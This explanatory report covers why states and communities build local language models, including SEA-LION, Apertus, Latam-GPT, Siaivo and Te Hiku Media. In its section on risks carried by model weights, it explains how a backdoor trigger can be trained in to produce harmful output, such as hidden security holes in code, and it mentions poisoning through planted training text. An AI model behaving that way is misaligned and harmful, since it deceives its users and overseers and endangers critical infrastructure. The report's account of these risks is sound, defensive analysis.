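# Why governments and communities build local language models

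## What a local language model is and how a government can get one

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, make the most capable ones, known as frontier models. A local language model is one built or adapted for a particular non-English language, country or community. Singapore's government pays for SEA-LION, a family of models for the languages of Southeast Asia. Swiss universities make Apertus, whose training text includes Romansh and Swiss German. About 60 institutions from 15 countries contribute to Latam-GPT, which Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates.

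These builders did very different amounts of the work themselves. The Swiss team trained Apertus from scratch, while the newest SEA-LION model started from a finished model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Understanding this difference requires a rough idea of how developers make a language model.

### From raw text to a working model

A language model works with tokens, chunks of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Software called a tokenizer splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary, which the developers set before training. Western models tend to split non-Latin scripts into too many tokens, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025), and meaning is lost when the tokens do not match the way a language builds its words.

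The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. The program uses these numbers and the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary, then picks one, appends it and starts again. The newest SEA-LION model has 27 billion parameters, and the largest Apertus model has 70 billion. The parameters' values after training are called the model's weights. They fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

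Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage. The developers start with random weights and feed in an enormous body of text. The program predicts each token, compares its prediction with the actual one, and shifts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists about 15 trillion training tokens for Apertus and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3, a model from the American company Meta. A standard approximation for the computing work is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the work.

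Continued pre-training applies the same procedure to an existing model, using new text, for example in one language. The base model already has general abilities, so D can be much smaller. In slides about Latam-GPT, the Japanese technology company NTT DATA (2026) estimated that training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would occupy 128 Nvidia H200 chips for 39 days, while continued pre-training on 300 billion tokens would occupy the same chips for about 6 days. Japanese developers have used both methods. *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (Saito, Mizuki and colleagues, 2024) compared 35 models. Those that continued from an English base were trained on 18 to 175 billion tokens of Japanese text, and those that started from scratch were trained on 130 to 1,050 billion. Developers also continue training their own models. For version 1.5, the Apertus team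 trained its 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens (Liip, *Apertus 1.5*).

After pre-training, a model can continue text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse harmful requests. Post-training teaches it to do both, using far less data that is more carefully selected, such as instructions with good answers or pairs of answers with the better one marked. Post-training can also use distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's predictions. SEA-LION's developers distilled their newest model from a much larger Alibaba model.

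Hosting a trained model means running it on computers that one controls instead of sending requests to a provider, and it takes much less hardware than pre-training. The model card for AI Singapore's newest SEA-LION model, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, gives a memory requirement of about 51 gigabytes. A single high-end Nvidia chip has enough memory for it and produces roughly 50 to 70 tokens a second for one user. Serving a whole civil service would take many such chips.

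What a model's maker releases determines whether outsiders can host it. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) distinguishes three levels. The maker of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, releases neither weights nor training data. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, comes as a file that anyone can download and adapt, though the training data may stay secret. For an open-source model, such as Apertus, the developers also publish the training code and information about the data, so that others can inspect the work and in principle repeat it. Lu and colleagues warn that most models called "open source" are in fact open-weight.

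### Local, national, community-built, sovereign

Saito and colleagues use "local" for models that target a language other than English. Programmers use the word for models that run on the user's own machine. Latam-GPT is local only in the first sense. It runs on the cloud service of Microsoft, which agreed in October 2026 to contribute $250,000 in computing credits, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure para el desarrollo de Latam GPT* (2026).

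A national model is a local language model that a state backs, or that its makers present as their country's alternative to foreign ones. A community-built model is a local language model, or some other language technology, that the people who speak the language govern themselves, rather than only contribute to. Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation for Romansh, has said that its translation system helped Apertus translate better into Romansh, as the Swiss trade outlet persoenlich.com reported in *Lia Rumantscha* (October 2026). The organisation thus contributed to a national model, but the universities still direct it. Māori data governance, which rests on guardianship and the consent of the community, is closer to the community-built idea. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), contrasts it with both market-driven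 and state-centred ways of handling data.

Governments and companies more often speak of "sovereign" models, a term with no agreed definition. Stanford HAI distinguishes a hard meaning, in which every component of a country's AI comes from that country, from a soft one, in which the government keeps some control over its dependencies. Companies use the word to mean control over their own systems and data, regardless of country.

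Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, whose tests found that such models do not always know their home country best, ran into the problem when they had to choose which models to test. They found no accepted definition in the academic literature, so they turned to policy reports, industry memos, interviews and government programmes to see how people use the term. Their working definition has three parts:

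1. Domestic companies or institutions are the main developers, typically with public funding or close ties to a national AI agenda.
2. The training data is local, or the developers selected it to reflect the country's languages, culture and values.
3. The makers present the model, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant, mainly English-centred models.

This definition is broad because none of its three parts concerns where a model runs or whose weights it started from. It covers Alibaba's Qwen2, the models of the French company Mistral, and Typhoon, a Thai model built on Meta's Llama 3. Dale (2025), in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, sets a far stricter test, under which a sovereign country can develop AI on its own infrastructure, with its own data and people, and without depending on foreign platforms or companies. Dale concludes that, on a strict reading, China is arguably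 the only country that passes. Apertus would fail because the supercomputer behind it uses Nvidia chips, even though it is about as independent as a national model gets. The label is therefore not very informative by itself, and it is more useful to ask who holds a given model's weights and where its users' data goes.

### Five ways to get a model

Those two questions are a good way to sort the options. The order below, from least control and cost to most, follows Lu and colleagues. Several of those researchers helped build SEA-LION or Apertus, so they know the work first-hand but also have some stake in it. They count a model as government-built if the government has effective control over its development, even when a university, a state-owned company or a private firm does the work.

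Paid access over the internet requires the least from a government. A ministry's software sends each request to a provider, and the ministry pays by the token. The ministry can start quickly and needs almost no hardware of its own. However, the provider holds the weights, and every request leaves the government's network. Lu and colleagues worry that governments could become locked in to one vendor and that sensitive national data could be used to train a foreign model.

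Some vendors, including Amazon through its Bedrock service and the Canadian company Cohere, will instead set up a private copy for a single customer. The vendor still owns the weights and licenses them to the customer, but the data can stay in a government-approved cloud, and the model does not change without warning. A dedicated copy costs about the same whether it is busy or idle, so whether it saves money depends on how much it is used. Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* describes how large technology companies now market "sovereign" versions of their products. France and Germany announced a European variant in November 2025, a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP that keeps the whole system in European data centres, under a board of European nationals.

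A government can also download an open-weight model and host it unchanged. Lu and colleagues do not treat this as a separate step, but it differs from a private copy because the government has the file itself and needs no continuing permission from a vendor beyond the terms of the licence. The data stays on the computers where the government chooses to run the model. The Swiss canton of Ticino runs an in-house translation service on Apertus for sensitive documents, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), and a Basel news outlet, Bajour, hosts the model in its newsroom. EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, helped build Apertus and so has an interest in choosing favourable examples, but Swissinfo independently describes Ticino's use.

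Adapting an open-weight model adds local knowledge to what the base model can already do. The builders may continue its pre-training on national text, or only post-train it. They may also leave the original weights unchanged and train small extra modules inside the model's existing layers, a method called LoRA that takes less computing power. The government then holds the adapted weights and decides where to run them, so the data can stay in the country. But it does not control how the base model was made. Most makers of open-weight models do not fully disclose their training data, and Brookings points out that the adapted model inherits the original's tokenizer and cultural assumptions. SEA-LION's newest model, for example, still uses Alibaba's tokenizer.

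Training a model from scratch gives the most control. The builders choose the text, the vocabulary and the values the model learns in post-training. They also hold the weights, and neither the training data nor the users' data has to leave the country. But this route takes the most money, chips, electricity and skilled people, and these needs grow quickly with the size of the model. The Swiss could attempt it because they already had Alps, a new public supercomputer with about 11,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which Lu and colleagues say triggered the decision to build Apertus.

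Governments mix these routes. An agency can license a closed model and post-train it on its own files inside a secure environment. Or it can leave the model unchanged and use retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in the agency's database and gives them to the model with the question. SkillsFuture Singapore, a government agency, analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter this way without passing citizens' information to the model's maker. Neither Singapore nor Switzerland requires its public bodies to use the national model.

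Builders also move between routes as conditions change. AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023, partly because the licence on Meta's first LLaMA model ruled out commercial use. Licences then loosened, while frontier models grew beyond what a government team could match with the text it could legally use. For versions 2 and 3, the team therefore continued pre-training open models, up to 70 billion parameters. For version 4 it went down to 27 billion, because users in the region said smaller models were cheaper to run. For version 4.5, from May 2026, it has done only post-training.

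### Who is building, and why

The seven projects below show the range. Some of these developers may have released newer versions since the date in the last column.

| Project | Builder | Main languages | Scratch or adapted | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.5 (27B) | AI Singapore, with state funding | Seven Southeast Asian languages, among them Thai, Tamil and Burmese; English | Adapted from Alibaba's Qwen3.6 | AI Singapore, May 2026 |
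| Apertus 1.5 | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | More than 1,800 in the training text, of which about 40% is not English | From scratch | EPFL, July 2026; Swissinfo, September 2026 |
| Latam-GPT | CENIA, Chile, with about 60 institutions | Spanish, Portuguese | Adapted from Meta's Llama 3.1 | TeleSemana, October 2026 |
| Falcon-H1 | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Multilingual, with a separate Arabic version | From scratch | Lu and colleagues, February 2026 |
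| HyperCLOVA X | Naver, South Korea's main search company | Korean | From scratch | Chae and colleagues, October 2025 |
| Airavata | AI4Bharat, India | Hindi | Adapted, by post-training | Lu and colleagues, February 2026 |
| Swallow | Institute of Science Tokyo and partners | Japanese | Adapted from Llama | Saito and colleagues, December 2024 |

The information on Latam-GPT's base model comes from bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*, a report on the model's February 2026 launch. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025), a survey by Ukrainian researchers seeking lessons for their own country, found that governments funded such projects in Brazil, Sweden and Singapore, companies funded them in South Korea and China, and both did in Thailand and Greece.

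Saito and colleagues name three motives for building local models: to advance research on multilingual language processing, to reduce the security risk of relying on a few foreign companies, and to promote responsible AI for the builders' own community. Dale's longer list includes better support for local language and knowledge, which relates to both the research and community motives. It also includes economic competitiveness, which should count as a fourth motive, industrial policy. A government may pay for a model mainly to create skills, companies and jobs at home, and the model can then be worth the money even if it doesn't beat its foreign rivals. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025), speaking for Singapore's government, described the S$70 million programme behind SEA-LION as a way to drive innovation, build research capacity and develop talent.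 Lu and colleagues, writing from inside the project, likewise report that Singapore wanted above all to learn how to train such models, and that worry about sending sensitive requests to foreign providers came second.

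## The case from security and dependence on foreign providers

Ukraine's government, unlike Singapore's, puts security first among its reasons for building a model. When Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, announced a national model in 2025, he presented it mainly as a matter of national security, according to TechUkraine's *Ukraine Enters the AI Race*. "It is impossible to control the narratives of foreign LLMs," he said, and he warned that Russian propaganda could shape them.

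Ministries, hospitals and armies have begun to rely on language models for ordinary work. The most capable models belong to companies in two countries, and those companies must obey their own governments. Even in peacetime, a state that depends on these companies can lose the service, expose its files to foreign authorities, or have a foreign company decide what its citizens read about their own history. It may have no remedy, because the decision was lawful in the country where it was made. Lu and colleagues expect language models to become public infrastructure, much like identity systems or healthcare platforms. The security argument rests largely on that expectation, because losing a system that processes pensions would be far more serious than losing a drafting tool.

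### Ukraine, Taiwan and India

In *Why Does Ukraine Need Its Own LLM?*, Fedorov argues that a domestic model would let the state run services "without storing data abroad or in insecure jurisdictions". He says it would also help the armed forces draw insights from battlefield data that no other nation has, and that public bodies and businesses could build products on it. The training text would exclude sensitive information, and the developers plan to publish the model after testing. Analysts would therefore presumably enter battlefield data only when querying a copy on Ukrainian computers.

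Danylo Tsvok, then the ministry's chief AI officer, said in RBC-Ukraine's *AI with Ukrainian DNA* that he wants a model whose answers leave no doubt about Crimea, the causes of the war in the east or the status of the self-proclaimed republics there. He said Russia has its own ways of "poisoning" the models on the market, which usually means planting text for developers to collect as training data. He concluded that Ukraine needs its "own primary source of truth". He expected the model to be 2.5 to 3 times cheaper than foreign ones, but gave no breakdown.

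Tsvok's successor, Roman Kyslyi, describes a less deliberate mechanism in an interview with Shevchenko (2026), *Від цього залежить наше майбутнє*. The internet holds more Russian text than Ukrainian, so Russian propaganda gets into training data by volume, and each good Ukrainian dataset reduces its share. Kyslyi concedes that Ukrainian products can hardly match the largest models from OpenAI or Anthropic, but he thinks open models already handle most tasks well enough and that keeping data in Ukraine matters more than the quality of the answers. This somewhat weakens the case for a separate national model, because an unmodified foreign open-weight model running on Ukrainian computers would also keep the data at home. A national model therefore has to be justified by its content.

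The model, which Ukrainians voted to call Siaivo ("radiance"), is an adaptation of Google's open-weight Gemma. Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, pays for the work and will hand the result to the state (Digital State UA, *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*). The ministry first planned to launch the model by the end of 2025 (ITC.ua, *AI revolution in Ukraine*), and later promised a test version for spring 2026. By August it was promising the test version by the end of December and public access in January 2027 (Ekonomichna Pravda, *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво" у січні 2027*). In November the ministry was still recruiting volunteers to check machine-read documents against the original scans (InternetUA, *Українців запрошують долучитися до навчання національної мовної моделі «Сяйво»*, 2026).

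Taiwan's Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE) comes from a similar worry about China. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from think tanks in Washington and Brussels, traces it partly to a wish for a system that reflects Taiwanese culture and calls it a counterweight to Chinese models, whose designers make them adhere to "core socialist" values. Taiwan is more exposed to this than most places because its people read Chinese. A Taiwanese user may well choose a Chinese model for its fluency and also get its developer's answers on Taiwan's status.

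India's reasons are less defensive. A review of national strategies by the British think tank Chatham House lists India among the countries that want AI mainly to strengthen public services, and mentions healthcare, agriculture and linguistic diversity. The government's IndiaAI Mission funds computing and model-building in a country that already runs much of its administration on shared digital systems, such as the identity scheme Aadhaar. The scale of these services also makes security a concern. If hundreds of millions of people had to go through a foreign model to get their welfare payments, its provider would have leverage over the Indian state, whatever the reason for adopting it.

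### Risks that arise when a provider runs the model

The most direct risk is losing access. A customer of a provider-run model has only an account and a key, which the provider checks with each request. The provider can cancel the key for business reasons or because its government orders it to, and every service that relies on the key then stops. Lu and colleagues warn that a vendor may suspend service without notice. For governments, an order from a foreign state is the greater concern. Tanner and colleagues write that countries have learned from export controls how dangerous it is to lose essential technologies, and that American threats of tariffs against allies, and even of military force over Greenland, have made the United States look like a less dependable supplier. The United States and China have already withheld other AI inputs from each other. The United States restricts exports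 of advanced chips to China. China makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, and banned its export to the United States in 2024, as Akimitsu (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence*.

Akimitsu's analysis of such inputs also explains why a cut-off can be worse than a price rise. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's unit cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ × 1%. Gallium is a negligible share of a chip's cost, so even a steep price rise barely matters, but nobody can make the chip without it. Similarly, if a benefits office's model fees come to 2% of the cost of handling a claim, doubling them adds 2%, while a cut-off stops the work unless the staff still know how to do it by hand.

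Price matters more where use is heavy. Lu and colleagues point out that vendors can withdraw introductory rates once a department has built its software around their service. Version changes are easier to overlook. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often replace or retire models within months to about a year. A department that has tested its benefits assistant on one version must retest it on the next by a date the provider sets, because the new model may respond differently to the same instructions. A private copy of the model avoids this, at least while the contract lasts.

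Confidential data is at risk because each request contains the text that the model has to work on, such as a tax file or a draft treaty. The provider's computers must process that text, and the provider may keep a log of it. The risk remains even if those computers are in the customer's country. Chatham House explains that the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. A Canadian government white paper warned in November 2025 that Canada's data sovereignty is at risk if another jurisdiction claims legal control over data stored in Canada and acts on it. A ministry in Ottawa that uses an American company's data centre in the same city is therefore still exposed. China, according to Chatham House, requires companies that store data within its jurisdiction to give the state access.

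In a war or disaster, a foreign service can fail even if no one decides to withdraw it. A severed cable, a cyberattack or a breakdown at the provider can end the connection when emergency services are busiest. Lu and colleagues argue that a government with its own model can keep it running inside an isolated network. That helps, but the data centres of a country under attack are within range of enemy missiles and depend on a damaged power grid. For Ukraine, resilience might mean keeping copies of the model's weights in several places, some of them abroad.

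### Risks that come with the weights

A government that downloads an open-weight model and hosts it avoids most of these dangers, even when the model is Chinese. Alibaba cannot read what a Singaporean agency types into its own copy of SEA-LION, and Beijing cannot switch that copy off. Chatham House says the Chinese model DeepSeek faces app-store bans in Germany over data protection, but those bans concern the company's app, not copies of the weights on German servers. The supplier can still stop publishing new versions, but the government's model would become outdated slowly enough for it to plan ahead.

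A developer's influence over how a model handles sensitive subjects remains in the weights wherever the model runs. The developer chooses the training text and, in post-training, decides which answers to reward, including answers about borders, elections and religion. Lu and colleagues describe this as power over how a model frames an issue and which conclusions it treats as reasonable. They give an example from the 2024 US election, when OpenAI gave more prominence to authoritative sources of information. Many people would welcome that policy, but foreign governments had no say in which sources counted as authoritative.

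States can also influence developers based abroad. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods can serve censors, points out that any company that wants Chinese customers must follow China's censorship laws. Since a separate version for each region costs money, the company might apply the strictest rules to all its users. As precedent, the paper cites Google and other firms that once gave in to such demands over their products and search results. These cases show that firms yield to enter a market, but they are weaker evidence for the prediction that firms would then extend the restrictions to everyone else.

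Building a model at home only partly solves the problem of content. The poisoning that Tsvok fears can affect any developer, including Ukrainian ones, who collects text from the open web without choosing sources carefully. A government that decides how a model answers also gains the power it objected to foreign providers having.

Hidden behaviour is the hardest risk to rule out. A developer, or an intruder with access to the training process, can plant a backdoor by training the model on examples that pair a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, with a harmful output. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests find nothing. A model that writes software for a power company could insert a security hole whenever the trigger appears in its instructions. A government that has the weights still cannot rule this out, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads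 source code, and further training may not remove the backdoor. Tanner and colleagues report that states want AI for defence and critical infrastructure without backdoors that adversaries control. They present this as a fear that motivates governments, not as a record of attacks. In principle the fear applies to Ukraine's use of Google's Gemma as much as to Singapore's use of Alibaba's Qwen, though a government will judge the likelihood of a backdoor by how far it trusts the supplier's country.

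### How concentrated supply is

The seriousness of these risks depends partly on how easily a buyer could go elsewhere. Economists measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. The index is 100² = 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market, and 4 × 25² = 2,500 when four suppliers have equal shares. Since 2023, American competition authorities have called a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

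Estimates for language models vary widely depending on what the researcher counts. Akimitsu uses traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, and separately counts frontier models by developer's country. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices and competition, estimates the market for running models as a service. Lu and colleagues cite a survey of business customers by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

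| What the estimate counts | Source | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage on OpenRouter, by company, July 2026 | Akimitsu | Largest company 19% | About 1,150 |
| Models run as a service, by company, early 2026 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | Top four 81% | 2,086 |
| Business purchases of model access, 2025 | Lu and colleagues, from Menlo Ventures | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 88% | At least 2,580 (calculated from the shares) |
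| Frontier models released in 2025, by country | Akimitsu | China 48%, United States 41% | At least 4,000 (calculated from the shares) |

The supply of language models has become less concentrated among companies. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, has fallen from 4,558 in early 2023, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. The study calls the present figure moderate, which is correct under the older US threshold of 2,500, but the market is still highly concentrated under the current, lower threshold.

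The supply of models has become more concentrated by country, even as it has spread across more companies. Akimitsu's index of concentration by country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, although the last figure covers only 23 models released up to July. If a provider raises its prices, a government can look for another among about a dozen companies. If Washington or Beijing orders providers to stop serving a country, customers there need a supplier outside the ordering government's reach, and few such suppliers make frontier models.

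Lu and colleagues use the index to show ministries where a national model would face entrenched competitors. Their figure comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the tokens that OpenRouter handled from January to December 2025 by type of use. For each type, it adds the squares of the developers' shares, then does the same for individual models. In this data, a few commercial providers dominate translation, programming, legal and health-related work. Lu and colleagues conclude that governments are unlikely to compete well in these areas and should aim for uses where public trust or local knowledge counts for more.

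OpenRouter's data has large gaps for this purpose. It excludes use under contracts that large organisations sign directly with providers, models that people host themselves, and closed internal systems, and most government use probably falls into one of these groups. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) explains that software assigns the categories by classifying about 0.25% of prompts, reading at most the first 1,000 characters of each. These prompts come from users who agreed to share data in return for a discount. Consistent labels start only in mid-2025, which casts some doubt on the early months in Lu and colleagues' figure. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability, so token counts are also a poor guide to spending.

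The Menlo survey suggests that OpenRouter is not representative of institutions, although Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, call it representative of wider use. Three companies held 88% of the business market in 2025, while no company reached 20% on OpenRouter the following summer. A ministry probably buys more like a business than like an independent developer, so the OpenRouter figures probably understate a ministry's dependence.

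OpenRouter's traffic data is informative about open-weight models. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13% of its weekly traffic in the year to November 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, and Akimitsu puts their share at about 66% in July 2026. A government that turns to open-weight models to avoid American providers will therefore find that many of the candidates are Chinese, which raises doubts about their content and possible backdoors.

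Training a model domestically means relying on markets with even fewer suppliers. Akimitsu reports that a single firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips used for training. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

### Money, skills and bargaining power

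Lu and colleagues make an economic argument against relying only on foreign models. Fees go to foreign vendors, whereas a government with its own model can charge companies for using it and spend the income at home. Engineers also learn to train models largely by training them, so a country that waits builds up what Lu and colleagues call capability debt, and catching up gets harder even as computing gets cheaper. They suggest small training pilots and national benchmarks as an inexpensive way to keep open the option of building a model later. Even a modest domestic model can also strengthen a government's position in negotiations with foreign providers.

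South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI in June 2025, and its lead strategist wants to free the country from the "neo-imperialism" of the US–China technology race, according to Chatham House. Tanner and colleagues describe a more general fear of becoming only consumers of foreign AI while the well-paid jobs and industries go elsewhere.

The argument about skills is the most convincing of these, since a country keeps what its engineers learn even if the model soon becomes obsolete. The argument about money is weaker, because much of a training budget goes abroad for chips. Ukraine, for example, is building its state AI infrastructure in a joint initiative with Nvidia. Bargaining power depends on whether the vendor believes the government could switch to a domestic model, which in turn depends on how good that model is.

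Tanner and colleagues add that talk of sovereignty can also disguise protectionism. They distinguish programmes that build domestic capacity while leaving the market open from those that shut out foreign providers to favour national champions. By that standard, the programmes in Singapore and Switzerland are not protectionist, because both countries let their public bodies choose other models.

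## The case from language, culture and community control

A foreign model might be of little use to a farmer who speaks only Khmer, even if nobody could switch it off. Governments and communities that build local models for this reason make two arguments, which they often treat as one. The public-service argument is that a state must serve its citizens in their own languages, and that foreign models do this badly. The self-determination argument is that the people who speak a language should decide what others build from it, and should share in the benefit.

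The argument from self-determination differs from the argument from public services. If an American company released an assistant that spoke perfect Māori and knew New Zealand's law and history thoroughly, someone who cared only about public services would be satisfied, but someone who cared about self-determination would still want to know where the company got its recordings, who had agreed to that, and who was earning money from them.

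### Why foreign models serve some citizens badly

A company can ignore customers who cost too much to reach, but a tax office or public hospital must serve everyone. If it moves its services to a chatbot, people whose language the model handles poorly get worse service than others. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, says in *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World’s Languages* that AI poorly represents the languages and local conditions of about 4 billion people. It warns against measuring progress by the number of languages covered. Meta says its speech recognition covers 1,600 languages, but Swahili in inland Congo differs from Swahili on the Kenyan coast, and a Rwandan mother may speak Kinyarwanda at home and use French for medical terms.

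Many languages are scarce in the text used to train language models. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that English is the first language of about 5% of the world's people but makes up 44.9% of internet content and 93% of the training data of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but only 0.057% of pages in Common Crawl, the free web archive from which most developers start, are in any of them, according to *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) by the South African research group Data Science for Social Impact. Pre-training improves a model by correcting its predictions, so the few pages in African languages supply very few corrections.

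Language models can understand a language better than they write it. A paper on Southeast Asian models by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT to translate between English and local languages, with 30 sentences in each direction. It got 28 right from Indonesian into English and 19 from English into Indonesian. With Sundanese, a language of western Java, it got 9 right into English and none from English. ChatGPT has improved a great deal since then, so the pattern matters more than the scores. Grasping the gist of a sentence takes less knowledge of a language than writing one, so a chatbot may understand a citizen's question but be unable to answer it properly.

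Fluency in a language does not give a model knowledge of every place where it is spoken. A model can write excellent Spanish, learned mostly from Spanish and Mexican websites, and have little information about how a Chilean claims sick pay. Other examples, from the Center for Global Development, are which treatments a local clinic actually offers and which ways of settling a dispute people there find acceptable. A model that lacks such facts tends to substitute what is usual elsewhere. Brookings reports that models give Latin American users phrases from Spain and get local acronyms wrong, and that ChatGPT once translated "asylum" into Haitian Creole with a word that does not exist.

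Foreign assumptions may also enter through a model's internal processing, which users can't see. The Carnegie paper cites research suggesting that multilingual models convert a question into something close to English in their middle layers, process it in that form, and convert the result back into the user's language. If so, an answer in faultless Thai about how to address an elder could still reflect English ideas of politeness.

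### Why some languages cost more per sentence

The tokenizer creates another disadvantage, which users never see. One common method of building a tokenizer starts with bytes, the units in which computers store text. The software finds the most common pair of neighbouring units in a large sample of text, merges it into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. If most of the sample is English, most of the merges will produce English words and word parts.

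The word "language" and its Burmese equivalent, ဘာသာစကား, each have eight characters. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Burmese character takes three, so the English word takes 8 bytes and the Burmese word 24. A tokenizer with an English-heavy vocabulary will almost certainly encode "language" as a single token. It may split the Burmese word into 8 tokens, one per character, or into 24, one per byte, if its vocabulary lacks those characters. A tokenizer trained on plenty of Burmese text could reduce the count to one or two.

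When a text needs more tokens in the local language than in English, its price and the time it takes to generate rise in proportion. Providers charge by the token, so a letter to a citizen that needs four times as many tokens costs four times as much. It also takes four times as long to write, because the model produces one token at a time. At 60 tokens a second, a reply that takes 5 seconds in English would take 20 seconds in that language. A long document that fits within the model's input limit in English may not fit in Burmese.

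The actual value of r lies between the extremes of the Burmese example and varies with the tokenizer. It tends to be high for non-Latin scripts, which Western tokenizers split too finely. A government that hosts the model at home still pays for the computing time and electricity that the extra tokens use. Only a different vocabulary avoids this expense, and the vocabulary is hard to change after pre-training. AI Singapore built a tokenizer for Southeast Asian languages for its first SEA-LION, but gave up this advantage when it began to adapt other developers' models.

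### What SEA-LION and Latam-GPT gathered

When AI Singapore began, it objected to the text other developers were using to train their models. By its count, 95% of existing models had trained mainly on English, alone or combined with Arabic, Chinese or Japanese. Southeast Asian languages made up less than 0.5% of the training data of Llama 2, Meta's model at the time. For the first SEA-LION, the team raised this share to 13% of a trillion tokens, or about 130 billion. Even so, 64% was English, because most of the available text is in English, and the rest was Chinese and computer code.

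The text came mainly from the internet, and the team adjusted the mixture to match the region's languages more closely. The team used only copyright-free sources. The Carnegie paper gives this as a key reason for training from scratch, since building on a model with undisclosed training data might have led to lawsuits. Avoiding copyrighted text presumably excluded most recent novels and newspapers, which best show a language in current use. Web text also underrepresents speech. Singaporeans mix English with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil in conversation but seldom write that way in official documents, so another Singaporean project, on trial with the civil defence force, trained its model to transcribe emergency calls in this mixed speech.

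Latam-GPT's builders relied more on institutions, collecting over 8 terabytes of text from more than 30 of them by November 2025. The material includes court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. Such documents record a state's rules and history, so they are directly relevant to what the builders thought was missing. The plan is for countries to adapt the shared model further, for example with legal documents in Argentina and school curricula in Mexico. Several Chilean municipalities have tested it as a way to reduce school dropout and improve health services.

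Its coverage of Indigenous languages will come much more slowly. CENIA's general manager expects that representing the region's full diversity will take at least a decade. Collecting data through institutions also leaves open whether the people represented in the data agreed to its use, which matters little for public services but a great deal for self-determination. A court or library can lawfully hand over its records without asking the people who appear in them, and a national archive may hold recordings of an Indigenous community that never agreed to their use in a language model.

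### Te Hiku Media

The best-known group to organise its work around that question is Te Hiku Media, a radio station in Kaitaia, a small town in the far north of New Zealand. It dates from 1990 and belongs collectively to five Māori tribes, or *iwi*. Its founders had reason to be wary of outsiders interested in their language. From 1867 the law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and teachers beat pupils who spoke Māori. The share of Māori who spoke the language later fell from 90% to 12% within a generation, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). Parliament made Māori an official language only in 1987.

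By the 2010s Te Hiku had decades of recordings of elders, and its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, wanted to put them online. Te Hiku built its own platform instead of using YouTube or Facebook. Its history, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, explains that anyone who uploads material to Google's services gives the company the right to make derivative works from it, which may include training software that Google then sells. When companies later approached Māori speakers for language data, Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's chief technology officer, compared this to "taking our land and selling it back to us".

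The archive needed transcripts, and few people knew the language well enough to write them. Te Hiku decided to train a speech recogniser, a program that turns recorded speech into text. Training one requires recordings already matched with text, so the team asked people to read prepared sentences aloud. It offered a $5,000 prize to the community group that recorded the most. In ten days, about 2,500 people sent in 310 hours of recordings. The team used them to adapt an open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation and reached 86% accuracy. People also contributed because they trusted Te Hiku to keep its promise to look after the recordings as a guardian and leave their ownership with the speakers.

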